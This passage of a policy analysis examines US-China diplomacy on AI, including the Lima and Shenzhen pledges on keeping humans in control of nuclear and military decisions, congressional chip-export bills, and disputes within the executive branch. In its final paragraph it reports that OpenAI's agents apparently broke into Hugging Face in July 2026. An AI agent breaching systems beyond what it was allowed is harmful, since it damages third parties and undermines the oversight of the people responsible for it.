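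China had not said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting but still accepted the sentence. Jake Sullivan called it an important first step for the two nuclear powers.

The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington then urged China and Russia to match it. Officials took more than a year to agree on the much shorter Lima text. One probable reason is that Beijing has long resisted nuclear arms talks with a country that has many more warheads. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. Beijing could have seen a statement on AI as the start of a wider negotiation about its arsenal.

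The three Western governments also promised more than Biden and Xi did. They pledged to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. "Informing" can cover the satellites and software a president relies on to know whether missiles are coming. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so a government could comply while letting AI detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person chose whether to launch.

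Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. In a crisis, when the daily chance of an attack is 1 per cent, about 91 per cent are genuine. A leader with ten minutes to respond needs to know how often the system is wrong, but nobody may know that if the software is new. If he trusts the system and launches, the launch is still a human decision.

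Leaders may also be getting less time to confirm a warning of attack. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, many at higher readiness. Forces that can launch quickly let a leader act on a warning before anyone has confirmed it. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first. That policy reduces the danger if China waits until an attack is confirmed, but reduces it less if China would launch on a warning alone.

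A less dramatic case suggests that the danger is real. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV retold the story as an example of the risks of American military AI. It can equally support the case for human control, since the officer caught the mistake, although a human analyst had already passed it on.

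The Lima statement doesn't define "human control" or give either government a way to verify the other's compliance. It also leaves out conventional weapons, though an AI-directed attack on missile bases or early-warning radars could start a nuclear war even if only humans decided to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't schedule further talks, and Biden had two months left in office when it was issued.

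### Other declarations on military AI

Outside their bilateral talks, the United States and China have rarely endorsed the same text. The main forum has been the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | What it asks of governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
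| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly; continue discussions | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, launched February 2023 | Test systems, review their legality and be able to switch them off | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Keep humans responsible; assess risks | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Keep humans responsible; set clear chains of command; test and train | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

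China endorsed only the vaguest of the four. Its diplomats had already supported human control in a 2021 paper on military AI, so not endorsing the other three does not mean that China objected to that principle. China has generally preferred to write such rules at the United Nations, where it has more influence than in a group that Washington or its allies organise. The PLA may also have been unwilling to accept even voluntary testing requirements, but it has not explained its view in public.

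The American position changed more. The Biden administration wrote one of these texts and supported the next, while the Trump administration did not join the declaration in Spain. Nine months later, Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi had privately agreed on much the same principle. Trump may prefer bargaining with one powerful leader to joining a text drafted by dozens of governments, which would fit his rejection of "globalist" rules.

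### What Bessent said and what Beijing published

On 10 November, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of AI, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Ten days later, on CNBC, he went further, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

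Those are three different rules, as some invented cases show.

| Case | Human in any AI military decision | AI not autonomous in major actions | Human involved in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders an offensive, then software picks hundreds of targets and drones strike them without further approval | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
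| Software answers a cyberattack by shutting down a country's power grid, with nobody's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both navies already have guns that can fire automatically, because a missile may arrive too fast for a person to react. The presidents therefore almost certainly did not agree to the broadest version, which would prohibit such guns. The narrowest version would forbid very little, since machines could run most of a war once a person had started it.

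China's account does not help to choose among them. It contains only Xi's general wish to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as Rediff (2026) quoted Xinhua, and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises it the same way. Xi could have meant to include weapons, but he had used almost the same words about AI in general at the White House in September, according to L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). His Shenzhen remark is therefore consistent with Bessent's account but supports it only weakly.

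The two presidents had a good opportunity to put the understanding in writing on the day they met, when they and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, signed a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), does not repeat the Lima sentence or mention AI at all. Russia might have objected, since it had opposed similar language elsewhere, but the United States and China could still have issued a sentence of their own.

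No one seems to have defined the terms either. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least some minimal limits on AI would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He was speaking about AI limits in general, but if the two men did not discuss definitions there, they are unlikely to have worked out what counts as a major military operation. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had received no answer by the time of publication (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

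No published account mentions a way to check the promise either. Checking it would require each side to let the other inspect its command system, which is among the last things an army would allow.

### A cheap promise or the start of a norm

On the sceptical reading, the Shenzhen understanding forbids only what neither government wanted to do, because no president wants software to start a war without his approval. Xi has even more reason to oppose this, since the Party's first rule for the army is that the Party commands it. He has removed his most senior generals in part to enforce that rule, so he is unlikely to give a machine authority that he would not leave with them.

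The two armed forces have meanwhile continued to automate. Early in 2026 Hegseth ordered a shift to what he called "AI-first" fighting forces. On 30 September, seven weeks before the summit, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. None of this breaks the narrowest version of the understanding, because a person can still give the first order. But if speed is the purpose, every human approval slows the response, and commanders will want to keep approvals few and quick.

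The more hopeful reading is that governments often state a principle long before they accept duties under it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France repeated the line in a January 2022 statement, reproduced in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, and three of them used it again in Shenzhen. The principle of human control covered nuclear weapons in Lima, and the Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, extends it to conventional war. Once leaders have stated such a rule, an officer can cite it when objecting to a system that would break it, and a diplomat can ask what the other side has done to apply it.

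The nuclear example also shows how little repetition can achieve. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the 2022 statement and began making nuclear threats. Leaders still felt some need to keep repeating the sentence, but nobody can show that it changed a military decision. All the governments had published the same words, however, so each could quote them to the others, an advantage the Shenzhen understanding lacked.

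For now the sceptical reading fits the Shenzhen understanding better, while the case that Lima started a norm is somewhat stronger. Either government could strengthen the Shenzhen understanding on its own. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American armed forces adopt AI, Frudd reported, though Congress has not passed them. Such a law would bind American commanders and give Beijing a published text to examine. China could publish an equivalent order from the Central Military Commission, though outsiders would be less able to learn whether officers obeyed it.

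The promise requires little of either government, but that cannot fully explain the missing text, because publishing one sentence about it should have been easy too, as it was in Lima. The presidents may have agreed in conversation and their staffs had no time to draft anything, or the armed forces may have objected once somebody asked which operations were "major". The officials who run the AI dialogue could not have answered that question for either military, and neither government has announced that military officers will join them.

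## Congress and the domestic cost of dealing with China

Congress does not take part in the AI talks, but it can forbid, delay or reverse much of what a president might offer there. On one view, this alone explains the lack of commitments. No president would dare to make a real concession, because members of both parties would attack it as a gift to a rival. If a president did make one, a successor could cancel it, so Beijing would be foolish to offer much in return.

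### What a president can promise without a vote

The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 to 5, and the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 to 26 in 2010. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027. Even if every Democrat supported a treaty on AI, it would need the votes of at least 11 Republicans.

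Presidents usually avoid a Senate vote on a treaty by making an executive agreement, which they sign on their own authority or under an existing law. These agreements are quick to make but also easy to leave. While Barack Obama was negotiating with Iran in 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump left the Iran agreement in 2018. Treaties are not much safer, since Trump also left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote.

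Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. It approved an interim limit on American and Soviet missiles this way in 1972, but asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with inferior forces.

Some AI commitments would need action by Congress whatever form the agreement took. An arms control law bars the president from accepting an obligation to limit American forces or weapons in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a new law. A cap on training AI models would mostly bind private companies, and no federal law clearly lets a president order an American company to stop training one. A president could try to use emergency powers, but the companies would probably sue.

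| Commitment | Can the president act alone? | What Congress could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold talks or run an incident channel | Yes | Withhold money, demand briefings |
| Exchange testing methods | Mostly, within export rules | Bar the testing agency from taking part |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Yes, as an order to commanders; a binding promise might need a treaty or law | Write its own rule |
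| License more chips for China | Yes, under the law as it stood in early December 2026 | Ban or delay the licences |
| Cap training by American companies | Probably not | Pass the necessary law, or refuse |

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are both near the top of the table, so Congress is a much better explanation for the absence of a cap than for the failure to finish these two measures, which it explains poorly.

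### The Wolf Amendment and the science agreement

Congress can restrict dealings with China without voting on an agreement. Its bluntest method is to forbid an agency to spend money on such dealings. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending law that barred NASA from bilateral cooperation with China. Wolf objected to Chinese espionage and to Beijing's treatment of religious believers. Congress has kept renewing the clause, now known as the Wolf Amendment.

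The ban is one of the strictest on contact with China, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests. It does not cover multilateral meetings, and later versions allow an exchange if NASA first certifies to Congress that the exchange will not leak sensitive technology. Even under this ban, NASA and its Chinese counterpart shared orbital data in 2021 to keep their spacecraft from colliding near Mars. The AI incident channel has a similar purpose.

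The clause also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its director under Obama, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in 2011 anyway. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not use a spending law to stop the president's envoys from conducting diplomacy. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law. Michael Kratsios, who has spoken for the administration on the AI dialogue, now runs the office.

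Congress could easily extend the Wolf Amendment's ban to AI. The spending law that contains the amendment also funds the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testers at CAISI. Members could stop CAISI from comparing methods with Chinese laboratories by adding its name to a clause they already renew. A ban on the Treasury secretary meeting a vice premier would be harder to defend, because it would interfere directly with diplomacy.

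The second precedent is the US–China science and technology agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979 and later governments renewed about every five years. Before it was due to expire in August 2023, a group of House Republicans urged the State Department to let it lapse, arguing that joint research had helped China's military. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, while the two sides negotiated. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it for five years that December.

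The new version of the agreement covers only basic research between government agencies and adds protections for researchers and rules on sharing data. The State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Republicans still complained that Biden should have left the decision to Trump, who was about to take office. Their campaign did not end the agreement, but it probably helped to remove the subjects that most interested China. American security officials also had their own reasons to remove them.

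Congress also requires the State Department to send it the text of executive agreements and, since 2023, of some important non-binding agreements. A president who fears a fight with Congress therefore has a reason to leave an understanding unwritten, although there is no evidence that Trump did so in Shenzhen. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons met little opposition. A defence law signed a month later made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

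### The chip bills and the reasons for them

Congress has spent far more effort on limiting what China can buy than on governing officials' talks with China. The broadest proposal, introduced in January 2025 by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have banned trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research between the two countries. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. Under such a law, an American lab that tested a model with a Chinese lab might have committed a crime. The bill has not become law.

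Members have made more progress with narrower bills. Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast wanted Congress to treat advanced chips like weapons sold abroad. "It is about the future of military warfare," he said. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had proposed a stricter bill that would also have banned the H200, but he backed the compromise because it would stop sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

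David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that Mast's bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Sacks had a point, since a president cannot offer chips in a negotiation if he cannot license their sale. Freifeld reports in *La commission de la Chambre des représentants des États-Unis fait avancer un projet de loi* that the activist Laura Loomer went further and called the bill pro-Chinese sabotage. American politicians can be accused of helping China whether they sell chips or try to stop the sales.

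A House panel has passed the Chip Security Act, which aims to curb semiconductor smuggling. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said China was trying to get round export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. His committee had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. Its sponsor, the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds, called chip smuggling a "grave national security concern", according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

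Republicans have sometimes disagreed about sales to China. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Republican senators in December 2025, Rounds called the discussion healthy and said colleagues were open to a range of policies. John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source", according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

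Only one of the measures below had become law by early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) describes its limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and other technologies. The others depended mostly on the annual defence authorisation act, to which members of Congress attach bills that might otherwise fail. VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as US lawmakers push tougher chip export controls* lists the main proposals for the 2027 act, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports which ones leaders had accepted.

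| Measure | Sponsor | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Sen. Jim Banks (Republican) | Give American buyers first claim on AI chips | Dropped from the 2026 defence act | Eastland |
| Outbound investment limits | Part of the 2026 defence act | Restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips | Law since 18 December 2025 | Mayer Brown |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (Republican) | Ban sales of the best chips; let Congress review other licences | Reportedly accepted for the 2027 defence act | Roll Call; Eastland |
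| Chip Security Act | Rep. Bill Huizenga (Republican) | Require chips to have location checks | Passed by committee; reportedly accepted for the 2027 act | VOA; Eastland |
| MATCH Act | House and Senate versions | Tighten controls on chipmaking tools | Reportedly accepted for the 2027 act, after some softening | Eastland |
| Remote Access Security Act | Rep. Mike Lawler (Republican) | Extend controls to rented computing | Similar language in AI OVERWATCH | VOA; Eastland |
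| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Sens. Mike Rounds (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) | Reward people who report smuggling | Passed by the Senate and sent to the House | *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* |

Eastland relied on unnamed sources, leaders had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. Lau and colleagues described a draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act with a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland described a ban lasting at least 18 months. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses.

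The two parties' agreement on chip restrictions is unusual in this Congress. The House passed its version of the defence act in July by only 216 votes to 212, according to *Scalise's Summer Update* (2026), published by the House majority leader. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version because of Trump's military actions in Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Yet Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted chip restrictions in the final act.

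### What the Nvidia affair changed

Huang had been the most effective opponent of these restrictions. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to reverse a ban on chip sales to China in 2025. Nvidia also led the campaign against the GAIN AI Act that year, with White House support. He lost influence in late October 2026, when The New York Times reported on his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips.

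American officials believe she gathered information for Beijing, which the Chinese government denies. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has admitted the affair but told senators he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. But he acknowledged people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, which is not a court finding that the company smuggled anything.

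Huang resigned on 12 November but returned eleven days later. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and the directors said that information from government officials had convinced them his return posed no security risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked which officials had spoken to the board and what they had said, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Democrats' concerns about chip sales now included the president's own conduct as well as China.

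Republicans also criticized Huang. After questioning him in private, Mast accused him of "willful blindness", and Moolenaar said that Nvidia's disregard for security had endangered America's lead in AI, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Moolenaar had said earlier that he wanted Nvidia to succeed, but not by giving Chinese companies its best chips, according to ANI's *US House China panel chair calls Jensen Huang's resignation "unfortunate end"* (2026).

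The public hearing on 3 December also showed that members of Congress can change a company's behaviour before passing a law. Nvidia and other chip companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible, but three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its software for locating processors. Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, approved the new chip restrictions for the defence act shortly before he opened the hearing.

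The affair sped up a campaign that was already popular. Mast's committee had voted 42 to 2 ten months earlier, when Huang was still welcome at the White House. Mast had obtained records of the Commerce Department's chip licences, and he published them on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping. By May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms, though none had shipped by then.

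### Voters and the new Congress

Opinion polls suggest that presidents have more room to deal with China than the mood in Congress implies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2025 that 53 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if development slowed. Both polls predate the Nvidia affair, and neither included a question about accepting a joint limit with China. Some people who favour cooperation in general might oppose such a limit if a candidate called it a concession.

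In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres also draw local complaints about electricity and land, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters want from talks with Beijing.

The new majority is unlikely to loosen the rules on chips. Meeks wanted stricter limits than Mast, and Warren said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". Democrats have also promised to investigate the administration's chip licences and Trump's role in Huang's return. Any official who negotiates a chip concession to China next year could expect a subpoena about it.

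The same Congress could make an agreement on AI safety easier to carry out. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand AI companies' reporting of safety incidents. Members of both parties have started a House caucus on AI safety that plans to help assess the causes of serious AI failures. The House version of the defence act includes a system for recording AI incidents in the armed forces. The incident channel with China would depend on rules like these.

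### What Congress has stopped so far

Congress did not prevent the Geneva talks in 2024. Joe Biden's officials refused to discuss export controls there, but his administration had introduced the main controls itself, so they had reason to refuse even if they did not fear Congress.

The 2026 talks continued despite even worse conditions. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen sixteen days after his party's heavy losses and a week after Huang resigned. Deals with China can also help a president at home. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that more farm sales to China could benefit Trump politically in agricultural states after the midterms.

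The H200 decision is stronger evidence against the view that Congress keeps a president from dealing with China. Trump approved the sales although many members of both parties objected, and Congress did not stop him. He could have asked Beijing for a promise on AI safety in return, but instead he announced that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the money. He had the power to make such a trade and apparently did not seek it, so Congress cannot be blamed for its absence.

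Congress's influence may be larger than this record suggests, because officials do not usually propose what they expect Congress to block. It will also grow if the defence act passes with the chip bills attached. If Washington then licensed chips in small batches, each conditional on China keeping an AI agreement, the January version of Mast's bill would give two committees 30 days to review each licence. Monthly batches would therefore give opponents twelve chances a year to attack the agreement.

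Congress would find it hard to block a batch of chips, because it would have to pass a joint resolution that the president could veto. Congress has the same power over arms sales and has never stopped one this way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Chips for China might be an exception, because few members of either party want to be seen defending these sales. If every member voted, the new Democratic majorities would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

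The act would ban sales of Blackwell chips outright, so there would be no licence to review. Trump has said that he does not want China to have them, so the ban would limit him little unless he changed his mind in a negotiation. He could still offer the H200, and Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in the H200 policy, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and Nvidia has stopped selling them to China, so the best chip that Congress would let a president offer may be of little value to Beijing.

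## Divided authority in the US executive branch

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs the AI talks, but a president who wanted to offer Beijing the H200 chip would need the Commerce Department to license it. American analysts often ask which Chinese official can commit Beijing to anything. A public quarrel between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in November 2026 gave Chinese analysts reason to ask the same about Washington.

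### From security officials to the Treasury

Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments, led the US delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva. The NSC cannot license chip exports, but its staff can press departments to settle their differences before a delegation travels. The State Department runs diplomacy, and federal law requires other departments to consult the secretary of state before they conclude an international agreement.

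By 2026 Bessent had become, according to Mint, the lead American official on relations with China. His department administers financial sanctions and screens foreign investment, so he can offer Beijing concessions on both, but he cannot license chip exports, test AI models or command troops. Marco Rubio, as secretary of state and national security adviser, now heads both offices that led the 2024 talks, but the governments have named only Bessent and He Lifeng as leaders of the dialogue.

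The table's last column covers roles that officials had made public by mid-November 2026. Other departments may have sent staff without announcing it.

| Office | What it controls | Part in the Geneva talks | Public role in the 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Coordination among departments | Co-led | None |
| State Department | Diplomacy | Co-led | None |
| Treasury | Sanctions, screening of foreign investment | None listed | Leads |
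| US Trade Representative | Trade negotiations | None listed | Joined the September trade talks that included AI |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Chip licences, trade blacklist | Commerce officials attended | None |
| Commerce: CAISI | Tests of AI models, with the labs' consent | Commerce officials attended | None |
| Pentagon | Military AI | None listed | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice and coordination at home | Did not exist | None |

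CAISI is probably the most important absence, because the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would depend on its staff. They work for Lutnick's department, which Bessent criticised on television on 13 November. Similarly, Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have to turn it into orders.

Donald Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force domestic work when he announced it on 4 October, though it might seem the obvious body to handle talks with China. He said it would coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's under secretary for research,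 Emil Michael. It had 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, is also the director of national intelligence, so his agencies would presumably help judge any Chinese warning. He is unlikely to argue for a limit. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

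### The dispute over Megaspeed

Bessent's complaint was about Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China. He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026).

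Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, drew on six high-level sources to describe the private argument. Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May and again in August, but Commerce had not carried it out. On 5 November Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Lutnick in the White House Situation Room and pressed him to act. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. There, Lutnick warned Trump that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who sided with the others. Trump then said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

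The sources who spoke plainly had little sympathy for Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. But Trump partly supported the sources' account on 16 November, when he told reporters that Lutnick "might've delayed" the listing to avoid "a blow up with China". He added, "I'll make a decision," according to Townhall's *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (2026), but the sources said he had already made one eleven days earlier.

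Commerce added Megaspeed to its blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November. The delay may have been part of a wider pause. Senator Elizabeth Warren had pointed out in July that the department had added no company to the list since 9 October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). The trade truce with China could explain that pause just as well as Lutnick's own views.

The rule on renting chips in foreign data centres added to the confusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control arm, said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale treated that wording as evidence of a split. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, said the bureau's attempt to distance itself from its own rule was unprecedented, according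 to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*.

Commerce disowned the rule but issued it in the name of its own under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, and will handle the licences. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. How much the rule hurts China will therefore depend on the department's licensing decisions.

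### What a Chinese negotiator would infer

On 30 October 2025 Bessent announced that Washington would suspend its ownership rule for subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and that Beijing would postpone its controls on rare earths in return. Braumiller Law Group warned clients in *(BIS) Plans To Halt Enforcement Of The Recently Issued "Affiliates Rule"* that the rule would remain in force until Commerce published a formal notice. Commerce suspended it from 10 November, eleven days after Bessent spoke. He Lifeng's staff could compare that delay with the roughly six months between Trump's first reported approval and Megaspeed's listing.

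The Commerce Department moved quickly when the president had just made a bargain with Xi Jinping and the step would please China, but slowly when its secretary, Howard Lutnick, thought the step would provoke China. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Bessent's promises of relief are fairly reliable as long as Trump wants the deal and Lutnick does not object. That conclusion would rest on only two cases, neither of which involved AI safety.

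Lifting a restriction can also be harder than imposing one. Under the export regulations, a committee of officials from several departments adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but removes them only unanimously. If Bessent promised to take the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence off the list so that its testers could work with CAISI, any department on the committee could block the removal unless Trump intervened. Under the voting rules, a majority could have listed Megaspeed months earlier, so the power to draft and publish a decision evidently matters as much as the votes.

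The dispute also complicates Beijing's view of Bessent. He leads the AI dialogue for the United States, but he also pushed for tighter export controls, and his department wrote the latest ones. Chinese officials may suspect that he is using safety talks as cover for an effort to hold China back. Or they may decide that he is worth bargaining with, because his influence over export rules might extend to getting one withdrawn.

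Chinese negotiators would want any offer from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in writing, because his public statements on chip exports have conflicted. On 13 November he said that Trump did not want China to receive any Nvidia chip above the H100. A week later he said that China could still buy the H200, a more capable chip, with a licence, The Straits Times reported. He may have misspoken the first time.

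Beijing would also have to decide how much to concede in exchange for the withdrawal of the November rule. WilmerHale questions whether Commerce has the legal authority for the whole rule. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its controls, and it had supported a bill to change the law. An American court might narrow the rule anyway, so China would be unwise to concede much for its withdrawal.

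### What survived the change of president

Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation at Geneva, has since joined Anthropic, and Jake Sullivan left office with Joe Biden. Trump's second term has had turnover too. David Sacks gave up the post of AI czar in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, and Trump did not name Clayton to it until October. Nobody held the post in May, when Trump and Xi agreed to begin an AI dialogue, or in September, when their trade teams held the first session.

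The lasting channel was economic. Biden's Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, met He Lifeng several times, and Bessent held an introductory video call with him in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, according to RNBO's *US Treasury’s Bessent, China’s He trade economic complaints in call* (2025). The two men then negotiated over tariffs for more than a year before AI returned to the agenda. That history probably explains the Treasury's leading role better than any expertise in AI does.

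Parts of the 2024 agenda continued under different officials. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI and kept testing models, and Bessent now talks about human control of weapons, which Sullivan had negotiated for nuclear arms. The US also kept trying to limit China's access to computing power, but changed the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

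The formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule, which also ended Biden's export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight noted. Yet the new rule is stricter on small orders. WilmerHale calculates that the old rule let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence. Washington's wish to restrict Chinese computing would look more lasting to Beijing than its interest in discussing AI, since the official dialogue stopped for more than two years.

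### What American companies have to report

The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of. Private companies build and run the leading American models, so their employees are likely to see a failure first, and the records are on company servers. Even the company may be slow to understand what has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

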